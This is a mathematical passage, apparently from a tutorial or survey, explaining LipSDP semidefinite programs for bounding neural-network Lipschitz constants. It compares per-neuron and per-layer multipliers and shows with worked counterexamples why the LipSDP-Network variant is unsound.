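$$(\Delta f)^2 - (\Delta x)^2 = -(\Delta x + \Delta\varphi_1 + \Delta\varphi_2)^2 - 2\sum_{i=1}^{2}\left[\Delta u_i\,\Delta\varphi_i - (\Delta\varphi_i)^2\right].$$

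Slope restriction makes both brackets nonnegative, so the right side can't be positive. Anyone can check the identity by substituting $\Delta u_1 = \Delta u_2 = -\Delta x$ and $\Delta f = \Delta\varphi_2 - \Delta\varphi_1$, without knowing how the solver found the weights.

No other choice of weights improves on 1. With ReLU activations and biases $(-1, 1)$, the network computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x - 1)$$

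up to a constant. This function equals 2 up to $x = -1$, falls with slope $-1$ until $x = 1$, and is 0 from there on. Its true Lipschitz constant is 1, and since the method is sound, it cannot return less. The function is the mirror image of the earlier example $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, for which no rescaling of the neurons could lower the product bound of 2. Here LipSDP removes the whole error.

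The same conclusion follows from the matrix alone. Exchanging the two neurons leaves the problem unchanged, so if $\mathrm{diag}(t_1, t_2)$ works for some $\rho$, then $\mathrm{diag}(t_2, t_1)$ does too. Their average also works and has equal weights, so we need only consider $T = tI$. The vector $(0, 1, -1)$ gives $z^\top M z = 4 - 4t$, which requires $t \ge 1$. The vector $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ gives $-\rho + t$, which requires $\rho \ge t$. Weights below 1 are too small to offset the output term $W^{1\top}W^1$, and increasing them beyond 1 requires a larger $\rho$.

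Changing the biases changes the true constant but not $M$. Pauli and colleagues study this network with tanh instead of ReLU. In their version, the biases $(-1, 1)$ give a true constant of about 0.93, so the bound of 1 is slightly loose. If both biases are equal, the two neurons always cancel, so the network is constant and its Lipschitz constant is 0, but the bound is still 1.

### What the program searches over

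The weight matrices and the slope limits are known numbers. The unknowns are $\rho$ and the diagonal entries of $T$, and the program is

$$\text{minimize } \rho \quad \text{subject to} \quad M(\rho, T) \preceq 0, \quad T = \mathrm{diag}(t_1, \dots, t_n), \quad t_i \ge 0 .$$

Every entry of $M$ is a constant plus multiples of the unknowns, so this is a semidefinite program and therefore convex. The program uses $\rho$ as the unknown instead of $L = \sqrt\rho$ because an entry $-L^2$ would not be linear in $L$. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) describes the condition as convex in $(T, L^2)$ for given weights.

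The constraints always have a solution, because large entries in $T$ make the lower right block negative definite, and a large enough $\rho$ then outweighs the off-diagonal blocks. Any pair $(\rho, T)$ that actually satisfies the matrix inequality proves the bound $\sqrt\rho$, so a solver that stops at such a pair before reaching the minimum still gives a valid but looser bound.

How many unknowns $T$ contributes depends on whether each neuron or each layer gets its own weight, a choice that leaves the proof unchanged.

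### Several hidden layers

For a deeper network, stack the input and all the hidden layers' outputs in one long vector $\mathbf{x} = (x^0, x^1, \dots, x^\ell)$. Two matrices then pick out what goes into the neurons and what comes out of them. With two hidden layers they are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} W^0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & W^1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & I \end{pmatrix}.$$

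The top row of $A\mathbf{x}$ is $W^0x^0$, the input to the first hidden layer before the bias, and the top row of $B\mathbf{x}$ is $x^1$, that layer's output. In general, all the hidden layers together satisfy the single equation $B\mathbf{x} = \phi(A\mathbf{x} + b)$, where $b$ stacks the biases. The increments are therefore $\Delta u = A\,\Delta\mathbf{x}$ and $\Delta\phi = B\,\Delta\mathbf{x}$, and the matrix becomes

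$$M(\rho, T) = \begin{pmatrix} A \\ B \end{pmatrix}^{\!\top} \begin{pmatrix} -2\alpha\beta\,T & (\alpha+\beta)\,T \\ (\alpha+\beta)\,T & -2T \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} A \\ B \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -\rho I & & & \\ & 0 & & \\ & & \ddots & \\ & & & W^{\ell\top}W^\ell \end{pmatrix}.$$

The proof is the same as before. Multiplying $M$ by $\Delta\mathbf{x}^\top$ on the left and $\Delta\mathbf{x}$ on the right turns its first term into the weighted slope constraints, which are nonnegative, and its second into $\|\Delta f\|^2 - \rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2$. If $M \preceq 0$, the two sum to at most zero, so the second cannot be positive.

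Writing the matrix out for two hidden layers and slopes in $[0, 1]$ shows its structure. With $T_1$ and $T_2$ for the parts of $T$ that belong to each layer,

$$M(\rho, T) = \begin{pmatrix} -\rho I & W^{0\top}T_1 & 0 \\ T_1W^0 & -2T_1 & W^{1\top}T_2 \\ 0 & T_2W^1 & -2T_2 + W^{2\top}W^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The corners of the matrix are zero because each neuron's constraint involves only its own output and the outputs of the layer before it. The matrix is therefore block-tridiagonal, meaning that its nonzero blocks are all on the diagonal or directly beside it.

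The middle row also shows how LipSDP differs from multiplying norms. The increment $\Delta x^1$ is an output in the first layer's constraint and an input in the second layer's, and it must be the same vector in both. LipSDP therefore accounts for how the second layer acts on the directions that the first layer stretches, while the product bound uses only the length of $\Delta x^1$.

### Removing the squared output weights

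The last block of $M$ contains $W^{\ell\top}W^\ell$, which is quadratic in the output weights. A standard identity, the Schur complement, removes the square at the price of one more row and column of blocks. For symmetric $Q$,

$$\begin{pmatrix} Q & S \\ S^\top & I \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad Q - SS^\top \succeq 0 .$$

For a fixed vector $v$, the minimum of $v^\top Q v + 2v^\top S w + w^\top w$ over $w$ is $v^\top(Q - SS^\top)v$, attained at $w = -S^\top v$. The large matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when this minimum is nonnegative for every $v$, which means that $Q - SS^\top$ is positive semidefinite. Boyd and colleagues give the general version, with any positive definite block in place of $I$, as the main tool for turning nonlinear convex inequalities into LMIs.

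Applied to $-M$, the identity gives an equivalent condition for slopes in $[0, 1]$ and any number of hidden layers:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \rho I & -W^{0\top}T_1 & & & \\ -T_1W^0 & 2T_1 & -W^{1\top}T_2 & & \\ & \ddots & \ddots & \ddots & \\ & & -T_\ell W^{\ell-1} & 2T_\ell & -W^{\ell\top} \\ & & & -W^\ell & I \end{pmatrix} \succeq 0 .$$

The additional row stands for the network's output, since the minimizing $w$ is $W^\ell\Delta x^\ell = \Delta f$. For the two-neuron network with $\rho = 1$ and $T = I$, the matrix is

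$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and eliminating the last row and column leaves the 3-by-3 matrix of ones, which is $-M(1, I)$.

*Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023) rescales this inequality, putting $\gamma I$ in both corners, where $\gamma = \sqrt\rho$, and replacing each $T_k$ with $\Lambda_k = T_k/\gamma$. The program then minimizes the bound $\gamma$ instead of its square $\rho$. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* uses a different scaling, with a variable $F$ for which the bound is $\sqrt{1/F}$, so a larger $F$ means a tighter bound.

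For a trained network, these forms all give the same number. The form without squares is more useful during training, when the weights are also unknown. Each product $T_kW^{k-1}$ then contains two unknowns, so the problem is no longer convex. Pauli and colleagues avoid this by fixing $T$, which makes the inequality linear in $\rho$ and the weights. This works only for $\alpha = 0$, because a positive $\alpha$ brings back a term that is quadratic in the weights. Wang and Manchester instead treat each product $\Lambda_kW^{k-1}$ as a new unknown and recover the weights afterwards by dividing by $\Lambda_k$. They also give a formula that turns freely chosen parameters into weights satisfying the inequality, and prove that it can produce every network that satisfies it. Solvers can also use the block-tridiagonal pattern to run faster.

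### Other norms and other architectures

The Euclidean norm enters $M$ only through $-\rho I$ and $W^{\ell\top}W^\ell$. Measuring inputs by a quadratic norm $\sqrt{x^\top P x}$, with $P$ positive definite, changes $-\rho I$ to $-\rho P$. Measuring outputs by $\sqrt{y^\top Q y}$, with $Q$ positive definite, changes $W^{\ell\top}W^\ell$ to $W^{\ell\top}QW^\ell$. These norms are useful when, for example, the inputs have different units.

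For the $p$-norms, Fazlyab and colleagues convert the finished Euclidean bound. The $p$-norm of a vector is the $p$-th root of the sum of the $p$-th powers of its absolute entries, and for $p = \infty$ it is the largest absolute entry. For a network with $n_0$ inputs and $m$ outputs, and for $p \le 2 \le q$, the standard inequalities between norms give

$$\|\Delta f\|_p \;\le\; m^{\frac1p - \frac12}\; n_0^{\frac12 - \frac1q}\,\sqrt\rho\;\|\Delta x\|_q .$$

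With 784 input pixels, $q = \infty$ and $p = 2$, the factor is $\sqrt{784} = 28$. The conversion is sound, but the factor depends only on the dimensions. A network that returns its first pixel has a constant of 1 in both norms, but the conversion still gives a bound of 28.

The proof needs only linear expressions for $\Delta u$ and $\Delta f$ in terms of the input increment and the neurons' output increments. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* therefore states the theorem with a general matrix $N$ that describes the network's wiring, in place of the $A$ above. Wang and colleagues keep the neurons' terms but replace the Lipschitz expression with one for a whole feedback loop, so the same kind of inequality bounds the loop's sensitivity.

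A residual layer adds a linear path around the neurons, $f(x) = Hx + G\phi(W^0x + b)$. Its output increment is $\Delta f = H\Delta x + G\Delta\phi$, and for slopes in $[0, 1]$ the condition becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} H^\top H - \rho I & H^\top G + W^{0\top}T \\ G^\top H + TW^0 & G^\top G - 2T \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

Wang and Manchester credit this extension to Araujo and colleagues (2023). The extension gives the exact bound for the one-neuron function $x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which equals $-|x|$ and so has Lipschitz constant 1. With $H = 1$, $G = -2$, $W^0 = 1$, $T = 2$ and $\rho = 1$, every entry of the matrix is 0, which proves the bound of 1. Adding the Lipschitz constants of the two paths gives a bound of $1 + 2 = 3$.

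Equilibrium networks depart further from the layered form. Instead of computing hidden values layer by layer, they define the whole vector $h$ of hidden values as the solution of $h = \phi(Wh + Ux + b)$ and return $W_o h$ plus a bias. A feed-forward network is the special case in which $W$ passes signals only from earlier layers to later ones. The increments satisfy $\Delta u = W\Delta h + U\Delta x$, and the same steps as before lead to

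$$\begin{pmatrix} -\rho I & U^\top T \\ TU & TW + W^\top T - 2T + W_o^\top W_o \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

Here the equation for $h$ might have no solution or several. *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2020) shows that a strict version of the inequality also guarantees exactly one solution for each input. If $h$ and $h'$ were both solutions for the same input, then $\Delta x$ would be 0 and the slope constraints would require $\Delta h^\top(TW + W^\top T - 2T)\Delta h \ge 0$. The strict inequality makes this expression negative unless $\Delta h = 0$, so the two solutions are the same. The paper proves that a solution exists by showing that solving the equation amounts to minimizing a strongly convex function, which always has exactly one minimizer.

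## One multiplier per neuron or one per layer

The proof of the LipSDP theorem works for any diagonal $T$ with nonnegative entries, so the user can decide how many of those entries the solver may choose independently. Fazlyab and colleagues define two variants with a diagonal multiplier. LipSDP-Neuron gives every hidden neuron its own weight,

$$T = \mathrm{diag}(t_1, \dots, t_n), \qquad t_i \ge 0,$$

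and LipSDP-Layer gives all neurons in the same hidden layer a common weight,

$$T = \mathrm{blkdiag}(\lambda_1 I, \dots, \lambda_\ell I), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0 .$$

Counting $\rho$, the solver has $n + 1$ unknowns in LipSDP-Neuron and $\ell + 1$ in LipSDP-Layer. For five hidden layers of 100 neurons each, that is 501 unknowns against 6. The matrix $M$ has the same size in both variants, because every hidden neuron keeps its own row and column. (The third variant of 2019, LipSDP-Network, adds a weight for every pair of neurons and is unsound.)

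### Why neither variant exceeds the product bound

LipSDP-Layer is the special case of LipSDP-Neuron in which all multipliers within a layer are equal. LipSDP-Neuron minimizes the same $\rho$ over a larger set of multipliers, so its bound is never larger than LipSDP-Layer's.

To compare LipSDP-Layer with the product bound, take one hidden layer with slopes in $[0, 1]$, and set $T = \lambda I$ with $\lambda = \|W^1\|_2^2$. Writing $\Delta u = W^0\Delta x$ and $z = (\Delta x, \Delta\phi)$,

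$$z^\top M z = -\rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2 + 2\lambda\,\Delta\phi^\top\Delta u - 2\lambda\,\|\Delta\phi\|^2 + \|W^1\Delta\phi\|^2 .$$

The last term is at most $\lambda\|\Delta\phi\|^2$. Using this and completing the square gives

$$z^\top M z \;\le\; -\rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\Delta u\|^2 - \lambda\,\|\Delta\phi - \Delta u\|^2 \;\le\; \left(\|W^1\|_2^2\,\|W^0\|_2^2 - \rho\right)\|\Delta x\|^2 .$$

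With $\rho = \|W^1\|_2^2\,\|W^0\|_2^2$ the right side is zero, so $M \preceq 0$ and LipSDP-Layer can certify the product bound. Its minimum can be lower because the last step drops the term $-\lambda\|\Delta\phi - \Delta u\|^2$, which is zero only when every neuron's output changes by exactly as much as its input.

The same holds at any depth. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, give layer weights that reproduce the product bound for any number of layers. In the scaling used here, they are

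$$\lambda_k = \|W^k\|_2^2\,\|W^{k+1}\|_2^2 \cdots \|W^\ell\|_2^2 ,$$

the squared norms of all the weight matrices that come after hidden layer $k$, multiplied together. With these weights, the estimate above produces a term in $\|\Delta x^k\|^2$ from each side of every hidden layer, and the two cancel.

### What a shared weight lets through

Suppose the input increments $\Delta u$ of one hidden layer are known. Taken separately, the neurons' constraints confine $\Delta\phi$ to a box with one corner at 0 and the opposite corner at $\Delta u$. If all the neurons share a weight, only the sum of their constraints remains:

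$$\sum_i \Delta\phi_i\,(\Delta u_i - \Delta\phi_i) \ge 0, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \left\|\Delta\phi - \tfrac12\Delta u\right\| \le \tfrac12\,\|\Delta u\| .$$

This is a ball whose surface passes through every corner of the box. The product bound uses only $\|\Delta\phi\| \le \|\Delta u\|$, which defines a ball centered at 0 that has twice the radius and contains the smaller ball. Giving each neuron its own positive weight stretches the smaller ball into an ellipsoid that still passes through all the corners, and LipSDP-Neuron minimizes the bound over these weights.

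A ReLU network with zero biases and two hidden neurons separates the three bounds. Let

$$W^0 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so its Lipschitz constant is 4. Both weight matrices have norm $\sqrt5$, so multiplying their norms gives an upper bound of 5.

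With one hidden layer, LipSDP-Layer has a single constraint, and in that case the S-procedure loses nothing. Its bound is therefore the largest output change that the ball permits when $\Delta x = 1$. The ball has its center at $(1, \tfrac12)$ and radius $\sqrt5/2$, and $\Delta f = \Delta\phi_1 + 2\Delta\phi_2$ reaches its maximum of 4.5 at $\Delta\phi = (1.5, 1.5)$. The corresponding solution of the program is $\lambda = 4.5$ and $\rho = 4.5^2 = 20.25$, for which

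$$z^\top M z = -(4.5\,\Delta x - 2\Delta\phi_1 - \Delta\phi_2)^2 - 4(\Delta\phi_1 - \Delta\phi_2)^2 \le 0 .$$

No ReLU could produce the increments $(1.5, 1.5)$, since the second neuron's input changes by only 1. They pass with equal weights because the first neuron's slack cancels the second neuron's violation. The first neuron's output changes by 1.5 when its input changes by 2, which contributes $1.5 \cdot 0.5 = 0.75$ to the sum, and the second neuron contributes $1.5 \cdot (-0.5) = -0.75$.

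LipSDP-Neuron can make the second neuron's violation count for more. With $T = \mathrm{diag}(2, 8)$, the same increments give $2 \cdot 0.75 - 8 \cdot 0.75 = -4.5$, and the constraint excludes them. These weights permit $\rho = 16$:

$$M(16, T) = \begin{pmatrix} -16 & 4 & 8 \\ 4 & -3 & 2 \\ 8 & 2 & -12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z^\top M z = -(4\Delta x - \Delta\phi_1 - 2\Delta\phi_2)^2 - 2(\Delta\phi_1 - 2\Delta\phi_2)^2 .$$

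The bound is therefore 4, which is exact.

### Rescaling the neurons

The weights 2 and 8 correct for a difference in scale between the two neurons. As the first example in the introduction showed, dividing a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $c_i$ and multiplying its outgoing weights by $c_i$ leaves the network's function unchanged. Collect these numbers in a diagonal matrix $D$. The weight matrices become $D^{-1}W^0$ and $W^1D$. If the multiplier changes from $T$ to $DTD$ at the same time, the LipSDP matrix becomes

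$$\begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & D \end{pmatrix} M(\rho, T) \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & D \end{pmatrix},$$

which is negative semidefinite exactly when $M(\rho, T)$ is. Since $DTD$ is again diagonal with nonnegative entries, LipSDP-Neuron permits the same values of $\rho$ before and after rescaling and returns the same bound. In a deeper network, the same argument works with one such $D$ for each hidden layer.

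The argument fails for LipSDP-Layer, because $D(\lambda I)D = \lambda D^2$ is a multiple of the identity only if all the $c_i$ are equal. Kuang and colleagues point out this difference between the two variants. For networks with one hidden layer and one output, the invariance of LipSDP-Neuron can also be seen from *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022). They derive a maximization problem whose dual is LipSDP-Neuron. The weights enter this problem only as products of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, which rescaling does not change.

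In the example, halving the first neuron's incoming weight and doubling its outgoing weight gives

$$W^0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

with norms $\sqrt2$ and $2\sqrt2$. The product bound drops from 5 to 4, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality no rescaling can bring it below $2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2 = 4$. The multiplier $\mathrm{diag}(2, 8)$ becomes $\mathrm{diag}(8, 8)$, which LipSDP-Layer can use as well, so its bound also drops to 4.

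For any network and any positive neuron weights $t_i$, rescaling with $c_i = 1/\sqrt{t_i}$ turns $T$ into the identity. LipSDP-Neuron therefore gives the best bound that LipSDP-Layer could reach over all rescalings of the same network, and its extra weights only determine the rescaling.

Using one multiplier per neuron can give a much tighter bound than using one per layer. The introduction's network, with $W^0 = \mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$ and $W^1 = \mathrm{diag}(1, 3)$, has a product bound of 9. LipSDP-Layer gives a bound of 5, and LipSDP-Neuron gives the true constant, 3. After the rescaling that raises the product bound to 900, LipSDP-Layer gives about 450, while LipSDP-Neuron still gives 3.

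With one hidden layer, the LipSDP-Layer bound is always at least half the product bound. If $\Delta x$ is the unit vector that $W^0$ stretches most, the ball has diameter $\|W^0\|_2$. The two ends of the ball's diameter in the direction $W^1$ stretches most have outputs $\|W^1\|_2\,\|W^0\|_2$ apart, so at least one output has half that length or more. A bad choice of scale can make the product bound arbitrarily large, so it can do the same to the LipSDP-Layer bound.

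Rescaling the weights of a tanh network changes the function it computes, but LipSDP-Neuron gives the same bound before and after, because the argument depends only on the matrix $M$. Kuang and colleagues show that the product bound for the rescaled weights is also valid for the original tanh network. An activation layer acts on increments as a diagonal matrix of slopes, and diagonal matrices commute, so the factors $D^{-1}$ and $D$ on opposite sides of the layer cancel. Minimizing the product bound over rescalings therefore gives a valid bound for any 1-Lipschitz activation without solving a semidefinite program.

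### What rescaling cannot do

Rescaling does not help with the earlier network from Pauli and colleagues, which has $W^0 = (-1, -1)^\top$ and $W^1 = (-1, 1)$. Both variants of LipSDP still lower the bound from 2 to 1 with the same weight on both neurons. The improvement comes entirely from monotonicity, which keeps the two neurons' contributions from adding up.

For networks with one input, one hidden layer and one output, simple formulas separate the two effects. Let $a_i$ be the product of neuron $i$'s incoming and outgoing weights. The ball argument gives the formula for LipSDP-Layer. Minimizing this formula over rescalings gives the formula for LipSDP-Neuron.

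| Bound | Formula | $W^0 = (2,1)^\top$, $W^1 = (1,2)$ | $W^0 = (-1,-1)^\top$, $W^1 = (-1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | $\lVert W^0\rVert\,\lVert W^1\rVert$ | 5 | 2 |
| Product bound, best rescaling | $\sum_i \lvert a_i\rvert$ | 4 | 2 |
| LipSDP-Layer | $\tfrac12\left(\lVert W^0\rVert\,\lVert W^1\rVert + \lvert\sum_i a_i\rvert\right)$ | 4.5 | 1 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | $\tfrac12\left(\sum_i \lvert a_i\rvert + \lvert\sum_i a_i\rvert\right)$ | 4 | 1 |

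Both variants use monotonicity to replace the product bound with the average of that bound and $|\sum_i a_i|$, the slope of the network when all neurons have slope 1. Only LipSDP-Neuron also replaces the product of norms with the smallest value that rescaling the neurons can give. Its bound is then the larger of the sum of the positive $a_i$ and the total size of the negative ones. This is the steepest slope the network could have if each neuron's slope could be chosen freely between 0 and 1. For these small networks, LipSDP-Neuron can therefore be loose only because it doesn't account for which neuron slopes occur together.

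### Choosing between the variants

The code that Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) released with the method includes an example network with two inputs, hidden layers of 10, 30 and 20 neurons, and two outputs. LipSDP-Layer gives a bound of 39.839 and LipSDP-Neuron gives 36.482, so using 60 multipliers instead of 3 lowers the bound by about 8%.

This example is a special case because the script draws all the weights at random between 0 and 1 and then halves them. With only positive weights, no contributions cancel, so the slope is greatest when every neuron is on. In a ReLU network, this happens for any sufficiently large positive inputs. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem on positive matrices, some rescaling of the neurons also makes the product bound exact. LipSDP-Neuron is at least as good as that bound, so 36.482 is the true constant of a ReLU network with these weights, up to the solver's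 precision. LipSDP-Layer's bound is higher only because of how the neurons are scaled. Trained networks have weights of both signs, so the excess for them may differ from the 8% here.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, compare the variants on random ReLU networks whose weights have both signs. The gap widens with depth:

| Network | Product bound | LipSDP-Layer | LipSDP-Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
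| 2 layers, 20 neurons each | 1.020 | 0.938 | 0.856 |
| 20 layers, 20 neurons each | 6.725 | 5.327 | 4.165 |
| 50 layers, 20 neurons each | 49.696 | 30.763 | 18.851 |
| 50 layers, 40 neurons each | 260.807 | 190.489 | 137.025 |

On each of their five two-layer networks, which had 20 to 100 neurons, LipSDP-Layer improved on the product bound by about half as much as LipSDP-Neuron did. At 50 layers, LipSDP-Neuron's bound was 39% lower than LipSDP-Layer's with 20 neurons per layer and 28% lower with 40. But all the methods Xu and Sivaranjani compared on four three-layer classifiers of handwritten digits gave very similar bounds.

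LipSDP-Neuron is the sensible default when the solver can handle it, especially for deep networks or for weights whose scale varies from neuron to neuron. LipSDP-Layer is useful when LipSDP-Neuron takes too long. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests with 80 neurons per layer, LipSDP-Layer finished a 30-layer network within the 15-minute limit and LipSDP-Neuron did not. Rescaling the neurons to lower the product bound before running LipSDP-Layer can recover part of the lost accuracy. The result is a valid upper bound for any positive rescaling, but a poor choice makes it looser.

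## Why the variant that couples neurons is not valid

LipSDP-Neuron constrains each hidden neuron separately. In 2019, Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a third variant, LipSDP-Network, which adds a constraint for every pair of neurons because neurons with the same activation function were thought to have to behave consistently with each other. LipSDP-Network is unsound, although they described it as the most accurate of the three. For some networks it returns a number below the true Lipschitz constant, including 0 for one small network.

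### What the coupling adds

Let $e_i$ be the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. LipSDP-Network allows every multiplier of the form

$$T = \mathrm{diag}(t_1, \dots, t_n) + \sum_{i<j} \lambda_{ij}\,(e_i - e_j)(e_i - e_j)^\top, \qquad t_i,\ \lambda_{ij} \ge 0 .$$

The diagonal part is the multiplier of LipSDP-Neuron. Each term of the sum couples two neurons, possibly in different layers. It adds $\lambda_{ij}$ to their two diagonal entries and puts $-\lambda_{ij}$ in the two off-diagonal positions that link them. For a network with 500 hidden neurons, the full multiplier has 125,250 weights instead of 500.

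To see what a coupling term means, take two neurons with slopes in $[0, 1]$ and set $T = (e_1 - e_2)(e_1 - e_2)^\top$. The summed slope constraint becomes

$$2(\Delta u_1 - \Delta u_2)(\Delta\phi_1 - \Delta\phi_2) - 2(\Delta\phi_1 - \Delta\phi_2)^2 \ge 0 .$$

We can plot each neuron's increments as a point $(\Delta u_i, \Delta\phi_i)$. The ordinary slope constraint requires the line from the origin to each point to have a slope between 0 and 1. The coupling term requires the same of the line joining the points of the two coupled neurons. According to Lemma 1 of the 2019 paper, the summed inequality holds for every $T$ of the form above and every pair of inputs.

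Allowing more multipliers can only lower the minimum of the program, so LipSDP-Network never returns a larger number than LipSDP-Neuron. The smaller number is a valid bound only if the added inequalities are true.

### Where the proof fails

The proof of Lemma 1 has five steps.

1. Take any two points $(u_i, \varphi(u_i))$ and $(u_j, \varphi(u_j))$ on the graph of the activation function. By the definition of slope restriction, the chord between them has a slope in $[\alpha, \beta]$.
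2. Suppose that $\varphi(0) = 0$. The origin then lies on the graph too, so the chord from the origin to each point also has a slope in $[\alpha, \beta]$.
3. Write each of these facts as a quadratic inequality, multiply it by a nonnegative weight, and add them all up. The result is the inequality of Lemma 1, but for the neurons' actual inputs $u$ and outputs $\phi(u)$ instead of their increments.
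4. To get to increments, fix a neuron's starting value $v$ and define $\varphi_v(\delta) = \varphi(v + \delta) - \varphi(v)$. The graph of $\varphi_v$ is the graph of $\varphi$, shifted so that the starting point lies at the origin. The new function therefore has the same slope range and satisfies $\varphi_v(0) = 0$.
5. Apply the result of step 3 to these shifted functions.

The first four steps are correct, but the fifth is wrong because step 3 needs a single function for all neurons. If neurons 1 and 2 start at different values $v_1$ and $v_2$, then $\varphi_{v_1}$ and $\varphi_{v_2}$ are generally different functions. Each has chords with slopes in the right range, but the two increment points now lie on different graphs, and step 1 does not cover a line from one graph to another. Revay and colleagues explained in 2020 that the neurons share an activation function, but their increments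 also depend on where each neuron starts.

The diagonal terms remain valid in step 5 because they come from step 2 alone. They compare a neuron's increment point with the origin, which lies on every shifted graph.

### The failure in numbers

Pauli and colleagues disprove the lemma with two ReLU neurons. For one network input the neurons receive $-1.5$ and 0, and for another they receive 0 and 1.

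| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | from $-1.5$ to 0 | from 0 to 1 |
| Output | from 0 to 0 | from 0 to 1 |
| Shifted function | $\max(0, \delta - 1.5)$ | $\max(0, \delta)$ |
| Increment point | $(1.5,\ 0)$ | $(1,\ 1)$ |

Each point satisfies its own slope constraint. The line joining them has slope $(1 - 0)/(1 - 1.5) = -2$, which is far outside $[0, 1]$. The coupling term is

$$2 \cdot (1.5 - 1)(0 - 1) - 2 \cdot (0 - 1)^2 = -1 - 2 = -3 .$$

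Pauli and colleagues print $-2$ for this value. The slip does not affect their argument, which needs only a negative number.

Larger diagonal weights cannot compensate, because neuron 1 moves with slope 0 and neuron 2 with slope 1, so each neuron's own constraint holds with equality and contributes nothing to the sum, whatever its weight. With a coupling weight $\lambda_{12}$, the sum is $-3\lambda_{12}$. The same construction works for any two ReLUs in a larger set, with one switched on, the other kept off, and the rest held fixed. For ReLU, a multiplier of this form is therefore valid for all pairs of inputs only if every coupling weight is zero.

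Other activation functions fare no better. Suppose that the inputs of two neurons rise by the same amount from different starting values. Then $\Delta u_1 - \Delta u_2 = 0$, and all that remains of the coupling term is

$$-2(\Delta\phi_1 - \Delta\phi_2)^2,$$

for any slope range. This is negative unless both outputs rise by the same amount. Only a function whose graph is a straight line rises equally from every starting value, so Lemma 1 is false for every nonlinear activation function.

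### A network with a "bound" of zero

A false constraint does not automatically produce a false bound, since a particular network might never generate the increments that violate it. The second counterexample of Pauli and colleagues shows that the bound can fail too. It uses the two-neuron network analyzed earlier, with $W^0 = (-1, -1)^\top$, $W^1 = (-1, 1)$, tanh activations, hidden biases $(-1, 1)$ and an output bias of $-0.5$. The network computes

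$$f(x) = \tanh(x + 1) - \tanh(x - 1) - 0.5,$$

which stays within 0.0843 of the cosine for $x$ between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$. Its Lipschitz constant is about 0.93, and LipSDP-Neuron gives the valid bound of 1.

Now use the coupling term alone,

$$T = (e_1 - e_2)(e_1 - e_2)^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two incoming weights are equal, so $TW^0 = 0$. The matrix $W^{1\top}W^1$ happens to equal $T$. The LipSDP matrix is therefore

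$$M(\rho, T) = \begin{pmatrix} -\rho & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z^\top M z = -\rho z_1^2 - (z_2 - z_3)^2 .$$

This matrix is negative semidefinite for every positive $\rho$, so the program drives the "bound" down to 0. But the true Lipschitz constant can't be 0, because the network's output rises from 0.46 at $x = -1$ to 1.02 at $x = 0$.

The variant fails because its coupling term forces the two neurons' outputs to change equally and cancel when both inputs change by $-\Delta x$. Between $x = -1$ and $x = 0$, the first neuron's output actually falls by 0.76 and the second's by only 0.20, because the second is on a flatter part of the curve.

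If the biases were equal, the two neurons would start from the same value and would cancel. But $M$ does not contain the biases, so a sound bound for these weights must also hold when the biases differ, and 0 does not.

The error can be arbitrarily large. For example, multiplying $W^1$ by 100 raises the true constant to about 93, but the program still returns 0 (with $T$ multiplied by $100^2$).

A result of 0 would at least make most users suspicious. Other wrong answers look plausible. Take the same network with ReLU activations, whose true constant is 1, and rescale its second neuron by doubling the incoming weight and bias and halving the outgoing weight. The function does not change, but the weights are now

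$$W^0 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Setting $t_1 = \lambda_{12} = \tfrac14$ and $t_2 = 0$ gives

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & -\tfrac14 \\ -\tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M\!\left(\tfrac14, T\right) = \begin{pmatrix} -\tfrac14 & 0 & -\tfrac14 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -\tfrac14 & 0 & -\tfrac14 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z^\top M z = -\tfrac14(z_1 + z_3)^2 \le 0 .$$

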